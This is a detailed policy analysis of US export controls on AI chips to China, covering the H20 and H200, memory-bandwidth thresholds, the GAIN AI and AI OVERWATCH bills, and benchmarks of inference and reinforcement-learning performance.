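In *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported serving DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model on its own H20s, with prefill and decode on separate machines. For prompts of 4,096 tokens, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or produced 5,700 output tokens per second in decode.

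The results also show that the H20's arithmetic speed limits its output when each chip handles many requests at once. Each chip produced 675 tokens per second with 32 requests and 714 with 48, so 50 percent more requests increased output by only 6 percent.

Zhang and colleagues took their tests of speculative decoding as further evidence that arithmetic limits the H20 at large batch sizes. In this technique, a small, fast component guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks all the guesses in one step. The chip reads the parameters once for several tokens, but it wastes arithmetic on wrong guesses. With one request per chip, checking four tokens at a time instead of two increased the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests, the same change reduced it from 675 to 554.

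Liu's calculations for a similar model on 16 H20s fit this result. If each chip handles attention for its own share of the requests, then at 64 simultaneous requests with 8,000-token contexts, memory traffic takes about 15 milliseconds per step and arithmetic takes 3. Memory traffic grows slowly with the number of requests because most of it is loading parameters, while arithmetic time grows in proportion to that number. By these figures, arithmetic becomes the limit at roughly 390 requests, and the 16 chips have room for about 640. Ant Group's 32 requests per chip would amount to 512 on 16 chips, though with shorter contexts.

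LMSYS, a research group whose software Ant Group also used, describes a similar system on 96 H100s in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Each eight-chip H100 server processed 52,300 input tokens or produced 22,300 output tokens per second, about 3.2 and 3.9 times as many as Ant Group's servers. The tests differ in ways that probably favor the H100s. For example, LMSYS used prompts of only 2,000 tokens and split the experts across more chips. But the correction for these differences would have to be large to turn the H100's 3.9-fold advantage into a 20 percent lead for the H20. Even if an H20 costs 35 percent as much as an H100, the H100s produced more output per dollar.

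The H20 does much better when a company wants to serve one user as fast as possible. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters on a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. A single request reached 271 tokens per second on one eight-chip server. The best reported result on Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, or 1.42 times as fast. Memory bandwidth predicted this difference much better than peak arithmetic speed did. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's bandwidth and about 45.6 times its peak arithmetic speed for the number formats used in the two systems.

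The same tests show the H20's limits on other workloads. Prefill for a prompt of a million tokens took 43.7 seconds on four servers (32 chips). In decode, one server had only enough memory for one conversation of that length. The engineers increased capacity by storing the experts' parameters in 4 bits and spreading the model over more servers. When serving many users at once, their most efficient system produced 4,670 tokens per second per server, but the article gives no B300 figure for that workload.

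### How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

Decode also became part of training as developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. In this method, a model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjustment is ordinary training work, but the chips must first generate the answers through decode.

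In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed each part of reinforcement learning while training an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks with 32 H800s. A successful training step averaged 366 seconds, of which generating text took 54 percent and adjusting the model 23 percent. Much of the rest went to setting up the simulated computers in which the model worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also finds that generation and training take comparable amounts of time, and that running them on separate chips saves 25 to 50 percent of the time, far less than the three- to fivefold speedup that engineers often quote. These measurements suggest that generation takes up a large part of reinforcement learning time, but not almost all of it. Its share also depends on the task, since Zhong and colleagues found that generation time grows faster than training time as answers get longer.

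The H20 is good value for generating tokens. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the H800 at rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. On mathematical problems, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many training tokens per dollar as the H20. For the same budget, a mixture of the two chips trained models 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as a cluster with only one type.

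With prices taken out of these results, an H20 generated text at about 95 percent of an H800's speed, rather than 20 percent faster. In training, it took almost nine H20s to match one H800, more than the 6.7 expected from peak arithmetic speed. The H20's advantage in generation therefore came from its price. That still matters for export controls, because a buyer with a fixed budget can get nearly three H20s for the price of one H800.

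The H20 isn't always the better choice, even for generation. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, a set that costs about the same. On math problems with few steps and long answers, the H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. In a game where the model had to respond to its surroundings many times, the H800s took as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s, because each response from the game gave the model more text to read and prefill dominated.

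### Was inference capacity the right target?

Somala argues that inference had become a main driver of AI progress, for three reasons. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing power during inference, and their output can serve as training data for the next model. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, run almost continuously. Automated AI researchers could test more ideas in parallel with more inference capacity, so a small early advantage might compound.

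He also argues that delaying controls does more harm with inference chips than with training chips. Because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic, an older chip remains useful for inference longer than for training. H20s that China bought in 2025 could therefore still be valuable years later. The 2026 LMSYS results support this, since H20s were still widely used and served a new model at a competitive speed.

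Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same case in an April 2025 letter urging the Commerce Department to restrict the H20 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She argued that the new reasoning models depended on chips like it, and complained that the December 2024 control on HBM had left out finished chips like the H20.

IFP focused on reported orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. Those chips equal about 195,000 H100s in peak arithmetic but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth, so how alarming the orders are depends on which parameter is used.

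The main objection is that bandwidth measures only part of inference capacity. A large company serving a popular model processes requests in big batches, and under those conditions the H100 produced several times as much output per chip as the H20. Prefill also needs arithmetic, and agents that repeatedly read web pages, files and the results of their actions do a lot of prefill. Somala counts agents as a reason to control the H20, but Gao and colleagues' game suggests that many agents would run better on an H800. Somala's argument would better fit agents that think for a long time between actions.

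Training from scratch also depends heavily on arithmetic, and IFP acknowledges that the H100 is much better for it. But Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point out in *Whack-a-Chip* that, according to Tencent's published notes, the company trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. They argue that better software and the chip's 96 gigabytes of memory made up for its slow arithmetic. IFP cautions that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, and estimates that the full training would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s. Hunyuan-Large shows that a determined company can train a large model on H20s, but it would need several times as many chips as with H100s, or much more time.

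The later debate over Nvidia's H200 also shows how much processing power still matters. The H200 has only 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the original H20, which would make it a minor upgrade if bandwidth were all that mattered, but it has more than six times the processing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls the H200 far better for training than any other chip then available in China.

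The critics were right that the 2023 limits should not have ignored memory bandwidth. The H20 gave Chinese companies fast responses for individual users, cheap generation for reinforcement learning and good performance on long conversations with conventional attention. But the limits on arithmetic still made large-scale serving, prefill and training considerably more expensive, so it would have been a mistake to replace them with a limit on bandwidth.

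IFP proposed keeping the existing controls and adding one on memory. BIS could restrict any data center chip packaged with the kind of HBM it already controls as a separate component, or it could limit the chip's memory bandwidth. The HBM option would reuse an existing definition, but it would treat a chip with one stack the same as a chip with eight. A bandwidth limit would distinguish between them, and BIS could adjust it as chips improve. In April 2025, the government chose bandwidth when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license.

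## April 2025: a license requirement based on bandwidth

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On April 14, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement did not depend on total processing performance (TPP) or performance density, and it was the first to cover a finished chip because of its memory bandwidth.

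The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, while critics had mainly been concerned about inference. The legal basis may explain this, because section 744.23 of the regulations restricts exports for certain uses, including supercomputers. Many scientific simulations depend on memory bandwidth, as decode does, but they also need 64-bit arithmetic. The H20 performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100.

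AMD received a similar notice for its MI308. The Commerce Department's public statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, named the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents", but did not define "equivalents".

### The three limits

The numbers came out through Intel, which had to warn its own customers. According to investingLive, which relays a Financial Times report, Intel told Chinese clients that a chip would need a license if it had any of the following:

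- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input-output bandwidth, meaning the speed of its links, of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two together.

Unlike the October 2022 rule, these limits cover a chip that reaches any one of them, so a chip has to stay below all three to avoid the license requirement.

The memory limit is the strictest for AI chips. A chip that reads its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second could produce at most 20 tokens per second for a single user of the last section's 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 57 on the H20.

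The link limit is much looser. The H20 has 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink and up to 128 from its connection to the host computer, or 1,028 in total if exporters count links as they did in 2022. It would therefore fall below the limit, as would the H100, whose links are equally fast. The limit does cover Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose NVLink runs at 1,800 gigabytes per second.

### Why limit the sum?

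Without the third limit, a manufacturer could build a chip with 1,390 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,090 of interconnect bandwidth, for a total of 2,480. The third limit leaves a chip with that much memory bandwidth less than 310 for interconnect. A chip that keeps the H20's 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth has less than 800 left for memory, slightly too little for one HBM3 stack at full speed.

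The limit on the sum of memory and link bandwidth matters because a chip can also use its links to fetch data from memory attached to another processor. In Nvidia's Grace Hopper, for example, the AI chip can read a general-purpose processor's memory over a 900-gigabyte-per-second connection. If BIS had limited memory and link bandwidth only separately, a designer could have stayed under both limits by attaching some of the memory directly and the rest through the links. The limit on the sum makes this workaround much less useful.

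The measure is still crude because it gives equal weight to a gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth and one of interconnect bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth adds almost nothing for a small model that runs on one chip.

### What a private letter leaves unclear

Nvidia's filing and Intel's figures don't match well. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, so someone who had seen only the filing might have concluded that a chip with 3,000 needed no license. By Intel's figures, that chip would be at more than twice the limit. Outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia loosely paraphrased a letter containing the same numbers or the two companies received different letters.

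A published rule would also have clarified whether the limits apply to gaming cards and whether exporters add up the bandwidth of several chips on one circuit board, as they do with TPP.

### Four chips under the limits

The table applies Intel's figures to chips designed for China. The link speeds are totals for both directions and include the connection to the host computer.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Links (gigabytes per second) | Sum | Limits reached |
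|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Memory, sum |
| AMD MI308 | About 5,300 | Not needed for the result | Over 5,300 | At least memory and sum |
| Intel Gaudi 3, China version | 3,700 | About 1,330 | About 5,030 | All three |
| Nvidia RTX 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 | None |

Like Nvidia, Intel had given up computing performance in its China chips but kept memory bandwidth. TechNode's *Intel reveals modified for China Gaudi 3 AI chips* (2024) reported that Intel might have to cut the China versions' AI performance by around 92 percent to comply with the 2023 rule. The full Gaudi 3 performs about 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so that cut would leave a TPP of about 2,350, just under the limit of 2,400. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* reported that the memory bandwidth stayed at 3.7 terabytes per second.

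Nvidia designed the RTX 6000D to meet the new limits. It uses GDDR7, the memory found on gaming cards, instead of HBM, and has no NVLink. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, 0.14 percent below the threshold. Nvidia had again built a chip just under the limit, but this time it had to give up performance that buyers wanted for inference. The RTX 6000D has 35 percent of the H20's memory bandwidth and about an eighth of its link speed. At a reported price of about $7,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20, it also offers only a little over half as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

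In September 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese demand for the RTX 6000D was weak and that some large technology companies had decided not to order it. Buyers could get Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which was faster in tests, on the grey market for less than half the price. Beijing was also pressing companies to avoid Nvidia's chips, so it is hard to say how much of the weak demand was due to the bandwidth cut. Still, Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the H800 and H20, which were much better value than the RTX 6000D.

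### Useful chips below the limits

The license requirement did not affect some of Nvidia's earlier chips for China. The L20, for example, was already below the 2023 arithmetic limits, and it was also below the bandwidth limits because it reads its memory at only 864 gigabytes per second and has no NVLink. It is adequate for small models but slow to answer a single user of a large one.

A bigger weakness is that all three limits apply to each chip regardless of its size. Unlike the performance density limit, they do not stop a company from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones.

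Suppose a manufacturer builds a small chip with one HBM3 stack, at 819 gigabytes per second, and 880 gigabytes per second of links. The sum is 1,699, so the chip passes all three tests. Five such chips together would slightly exceed the H20's memory bandwidth, and each chip's links would be nearly as fast as the H20's. If each chip had a TPP just under 1,600, where no density limit applies, the five together would have more than three times the H20's arithmetic speed.

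They would be expensive, since each would need its own package and probably its own circuit board. A small manufacturer might find this worthwhile if its customers had no better choice, but Nvidia chose to build one large chip with slower memory.

The limits also do not distinguish HBM from ordinary graphics memory. One stack of HBM3E can deliver about 1,200 gigabytes per second, which is below the memory limit. A smuggler could therefore attach one stack to a decoy processor without reaching any of the April thresholds, but a second stack would exceed the memory limit.

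### Ordinary products above or near the limits

Gaming cards had already reached these speeds. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 gigabytes per second, which exceeds both the limit on memory bandwidth and the limit on the sum. Nvidia sold a version for China, the RTX 5090D, with slower AI arithmetic but the same memory. In August 2025 it replaced that card with the RTX 5090D V2, which has the same arithmetic speed but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. Nvidia very likely cut the bandwidth because of the April limits, which suggests that the limits had no exemption for gaming cards.

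Server processors also come close to the limits. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors, which run ordinary business software, read memory at about 600 gigabytes per second. Their 128 general-purpose connections for storage, network cards and other devices add about 1,000 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of roughly 1,600. AMD has advertised memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second for the next generation, which alone would exceed the memory limit.

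Chips for network switches far exceed the link limit. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 moves 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction but does hardly any arithmetic. Unlike the 2022 rule, a rule that covers any chip with fast links needs an explicit exemption for switch chips. The exemption hardly matters in a letter to a few AI chipmakers, because officials choose who receives it, but it is much more important in a law that applies to everyone.

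### The reversal in July and August 2025

The administration changed course within about three months. In July, as part of a trade truce with China, it signaled that it would allow H20 sales, and in August President Trump offered to permit them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The license requirement and its thresholds stayed the same, but applications had become more likely to be approved.

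Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Nvidia warned investors that such a request could expose it to lawsuits.

Chinese officials then pressed companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, Gordon reports, and questioned whether the chips contained back doors or remote off switches. Nvidia denied that they did. It shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. Kress said sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased, but Nvidia later reported only about $50 million. From August on, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep H20s out of China.

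Because of the April license requirement, NVIDIA (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of the chips before the requirement took effect but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. AMD expected charges of up to $800 million.

The losses were so large partly because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted it. Such losses may deter manufacturers from designing chips just below a threshold, since the government can change the threshold after they have paid for production. But they did not deter Nvidia, which was preparing another such chip, the RTX 6000D, within months.

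### The GAIN AI Act

Members of Congress soon put the same numbers into proposed laws. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers any chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth or 1,700 of the two combined. It also covers chips that meet either of two combinations of TPP and performance density from the 2023 rule. The bandwidth figures exactly match those in Intel's account of the letters, which supports that account.

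The bill instead used these numbers to define which chips a company would have to offer to American customers for at least 15 business days before selling them to China. The company would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders. Without that certification, BIS would have to refuse the license.

Memory bandwidth makes some sense as a test regardless of what China might do with the chips. Chips with very high bandwidth usually need HBM and advanced packaging, which were in short supply, so making an H20 for China could leave less of both for American buyers' chips. The RTX 6000D uses ordinary graphics memory and competes less directly for these inputs.

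The amendment as filed had no exemption for gaming cards or server processors. A separate version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), excluded chips that their makers do not design or market for data centers. That would exempt an RTX 5090 but not a server processor or a network switch. For the first three years, BIS could not have added new parameters to the definition.

Mondaq notes that the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill it passed on October 9, 2025, but the House version left it out. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support. Congress dropped it from the final bill, and it never became law.

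### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a stricter bill in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides chips into two groups, and bandwidth counts in only one of them.

The bill's "covered" chips include any that meet the three bandwidth limits or the 2023 arithmetic limits. Exporting them to China would require a license, and BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. The bill would also cancel existing licenses and make BIS refuse new ones until the administration had given Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI.

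"Restricted" chips are the more powerful ones, for which BIS would have to refuse every license. They are defined only by TPP and performance density. The main TPP limit is 21,000, the same as the ceiling BIS adopted for case-by-case review in January 2026. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the limits fall to those of the 2023 rule, such as a TPP of 4,800.

As a result, the bill would ban a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 and slow memory. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth would be covered but not restricted, so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress, even though it would be much better than the banned chip at decode for a single user. The ban therefore has the same gap as the 2023 rule, although officials could still stop the sale by denying a license.

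The bill exempts chips not meant for data centers. It also exempts central processing units, which keeps it from covering server processors. It may cover network switches, depending on whether they contain "digital processing units", a term the bill does not define.

BIS could not change the limits until two years after it submitted the strategy, and then only after consulting Congress and winning a vote among the agencies that handle export policy. This delay weakens a bandwidth limit less than an arithmetic one because bandwidth grows more slowly. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data center chips, memory bandwidth grows about 1.5-fold in two years, while 16-bit arithmetic speed grows 2.6-fold.

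In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that the Senate's version of the next defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, with the ban on the most advanced chips set to last 18 months (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But in mid-November, Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026) still described the amendment containing such a ban as a proposal.

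On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported a day later that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bill. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed it and negotiators had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether the text still included the three bandwidth limits.

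## January 2026: higher ceilings for case-by-case approval

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and that 25 percent of the sales would be "paid to" the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the rule that BIS issued the next month as essentially codifying his statements. Since January 15, 2026, officials have reviewed an application to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip is below both of these ceilings and the exporter meets a list of conditions:

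- total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the 3A090 limit of 4,800, but applications to export it no longer face a presumption of denial. That presumption still applies to any chip that reaches either ceiling.

This was the first published rule to use a finished chip's memory bandwidth, but the bandwidth ceiling matters only for chips that already need a license. Suppose a manufacturer built a chip with a TPP of 2,300, a die of 800 square millimeters, and memory bandwidth of 7,000 gigabytes per second. The chip would exceed the new ceiling but fall outside 3A090, so the manufacturer could sell it to China without a license unless BIS had sent the manufacturer a letter like those of April 2025.

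The new policy also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia, for example, does not benefit from the policy.

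### How closely the ceilings fit two products

BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table compares them with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. A Blackwell chip has two large dies that work as one, so a half-size version would have one die and half the memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP ceiling | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Share of bandwidth ceiling | Below both? |
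|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 99% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B200, fastest version | 40,000 | 190% | 8,000 | 123% | No |
| Half a B200 | 20,000 | 95% | 4,000 | 62% | Yes |
| B300 | 56,000 | 267% | 8,000 | 123% | No |
| Half a B300 | 28,000 | 133% | 4,000 | 62% | No |

The figures for the first two chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives 15,832. The MI325X performs about 1,300 trillion, which gives 20,800. AMD's more exact figure of 1,307 trillion would put the chip less than half a percent below the ceiling.

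The H200 would have fit under much lower ceilings, such as 16,000 and 5,000. The ceilings are higher because of AMD's MI325X. BIS gives no calculation that connects 21,000 or 6,500 to any danger, and the point at which a chip becomes too risky is unlikely to fall just above the speed of AMD's product by chance.

The tariff that Trump imposed the day after BIS released the rule makes the method even clearer. It takes 25 percent of the value of imported chips, with exemptions for many American uses, and is how the government collects its share of the H200 sales. According to Mayer Brown, it applies to chips in either of two narrow bands:

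- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The H200 falls in one band and the MI325X in the other. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200 but falls in neither band because its memory is too slow. The bands' technical limits effectively describe particular products, and the export ceilings do much the same.

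One advantage of setting a limit this way is that officials know what an H200 can do and manufacturers know at once whether their chips qualify. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argues that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest technology. But how far behind they are depends on the parameter. The B300 has 3.5 times the H200's TPP but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, and only 1.33 times the MI325X's memory bandwidth. With the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, a single user could get at most 69 tokens per second from an H200, 86 from an MI325X and 114 from a B300. Because memory bandwidth improves slowly, a ceiling based on older products allows chips that are closer to the latest ones in decode than in training.

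### Would a half-size Blackwell qualify?

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a chip for China called the B30A, with one die and about half the computing power of a B300. If its speeds are half the B300's, it would exceed the TPP ceiling, but only because of its 4-bit mode. Its 16-bit speed of about 1,125 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 18,000, which is below the ceiling. Nvidia could comply by slowing the 4-bit mode by a quarter, from 7,000 trillion operations per second to just under 5,250 trillion.

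Half a B200 would already fit under the ceilings. It would have 26 percent more TPP than an H200, and for models that can use 4-bit arithmetic, it would perform 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H200 does at 8 bits. The H200 would still have 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

So a modern chip could fit under the ceilings and still be better than the H200 at much of the work the government worries about. A condition about sales stands in its way. BIS's summary of the rule limits it to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, and the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) interprets this as covering only chips on sale by January 13, 2026. But the amended regulations contain no such date. If the date isn't binding, Nvidia could start selling a half-size Blackwell in the United States and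 later apply to export it.

### Conditions on sales and supply

The regulations do cap volume. For each product, an exporter must show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so it must have sold at least two chips at home for each one it sends there. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so an older chip has a larger allowance than a new one.

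The cap deals with a problem that earlier rules left open. A chip made mainly for China, like the H20, could not meet it, so a manufacturer has little reason to design one just below the new ceilings. Chips that need no license, such as the L20, don't have to meet the conditions, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that companies can no longer sell reduced versions only to China. It argues more convincingly that a small chip company would have to win American customers from Nvidia and AMD before it could sell to China.

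The exporter must also certify that its exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must further certify that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.

A company probably can't be sure of either. Nvidia can't know what its customers will order next month, and it doesn't decide what TSMC would make with a production slot that Nvidia gave up. When demand exceeds supply, nearly every advanced chip made for one customer means a wait for another. Exporters could rely on the allowance for normal lead times, since a wait of many months may be normal in a shortage, but then the certification means much less. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about the risk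 of certifying.

The foundry condition also does not cover memory, which was scarce worldwide in 2026. Memory companies make HBM in their own factories, not at foundries. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory in two H200s could roughly equip one B300. An exporter could truthfully certify that it had taken no foundry capacity from Americans while using memory needed for American orders. The condition about delays would cover this case only if the exporter could trace a late delivery to its sales in China.

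### Conditions on buyers

Other certifications concern the buyer. The chips must not be for military or weapons uses, and the buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer also needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of models trained on the chips with users not named in the license.

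An exporter has to rely on the buyer for most of this information. BIS can check it before granting a license but has much less control after the chips arrive. Copying a model's parameters only requires a file transfer, and an American chip company has no obvious way to detect that transfer inside a Chinese data center.

By comparison, the technical certifications are easy to verify because an independent laboratory tests the chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason.

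### Why report a figure without limiting it?

Applicants must report the two figures that have ceilings, along with interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in the chip's package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the conditions will let it see more of what companies export, but it does not explain why it set no limits on the last three figures.

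The figures help identify the product. The applicant must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch, so it can't quietly ship an improved chip under an old name. Officials can also weigh the figures case by case. Where a figure has no fixed limit, manufacturers can't design a chip to stay just within it, but exporters can't predict how much weight officials will give that figure.

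The ceilings leave out memory capacity, which makes a large difference to inference. With the same 70-billion-parameter model and conversations of 32,000 tokens, an H200 has room for 13 conversations after loading the parameters, and an MI325X, with 256 gigabytes, has room for 35. With their memory full, the H200 could produce at most about 450 tokens per second and the MI325X about 830. The AMD chip's output is 84 percent higher, although its bandwidth is only 25 percent higher. Two chips with the same TPP and memory bandwidth can therefore serve very different numbers of users.

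The lack of a limit on interconnect bandwidth also reopens a gap that the April 2025 letters had narrowed by limiting the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth. A designer could attach memory directly at 6,400 gigabytes per second and add another 2,000 through the links, which the exporter would count as interconnect bandwidth. The chip could then read 8,400 gigabytes per second in total and still be under the memory bandwidth ceiling. Officials would see the high link speed in the application and would have to decide how to weigh it.

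BIS could have set a link limit without excluding either of its examples. Including connections to the host computer, the H200's links total 1,028 gigabytes per second and the MI325X's total 1,024. The April 2025 limit of 1,100 would have allowed both and excluded a full Blackwell chip. The very fast connection between Blackwell's two dies would not count toward the limit, because the definition excludes traffic inside a package.

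The power figure is harder to explain. Combined with TPP, it gives a chip's energy efficiency, which might help officials estimate how much computing a buyer could run on its electricity supply. The laboratory does not have to confirm the power figure.

### The argument for selling H200s

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sales give Nvidia and AMD money to spend on research, and Chinese developers who use American chips keep writing software for those chips. Trump also cited American jobs and manufacturing.

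The administration had another reason, reported in December 2025. The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged it in a letter to the commerce secretary. According to the letter, White House officials had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On that view, if China could soon supply itself, refusing to sell H200s would lose Nvidia a market without holding China back.

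CloudMatrix needs 384 chips to compete with 72 of Nvidia's, so even equal performance is weak evidence of how good each chip is. The production estimate looks less accurate in hindsight, because a shortage of HBM has limited Huawei's output. China does not already have an equivalent of the H200 in quantity. Some critics have proposed tying export limits to what Chinese companies can actually make.

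### The objections

On January 14, the day after BIS released the rule, nearly everyone who spoke about the sales at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing was skeptical. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued that private Chinese companies use such chips for work that ends up helping the military. A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 to advance his chip export bill, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

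FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in July that Chinese companies were short of computing power while they waited for domestic chips to improve, and that even limited American sales would ease the shortage and give China time to finish switching to them. This reverses the usual claim that selling chips keeps China dependent. Both effects could occur if buyers use H200s now and switch to Huawei later, especially if Beijing pushes them to. China's behavior in 2026 fits FDD's account better than the administration's.

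### What the two governments allowed in 2026

BIS had expected about 100 more applications a year under the rule. In November, Mast released license records that are normally confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China. BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them, or about 26 percent, between December 2025, shortly before the rule, and May 2026, but it had not necessarily refused the rest.

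EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists some of the approvals. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video company Kuaishou, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. If AMD's 300,000 chips were all MI325Xs under the January rule, AMD would need at least 600,000 US sales of the same chip to meet the volume cap. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so outsiders can't check whether it meets the cap.

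If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would have 4.5 times the total peak arithmetic performance of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2025, giving them much more capacity for training. They would have about 19 percent less total memory bandwidth, the measure that critics of the H20 had emphasized.

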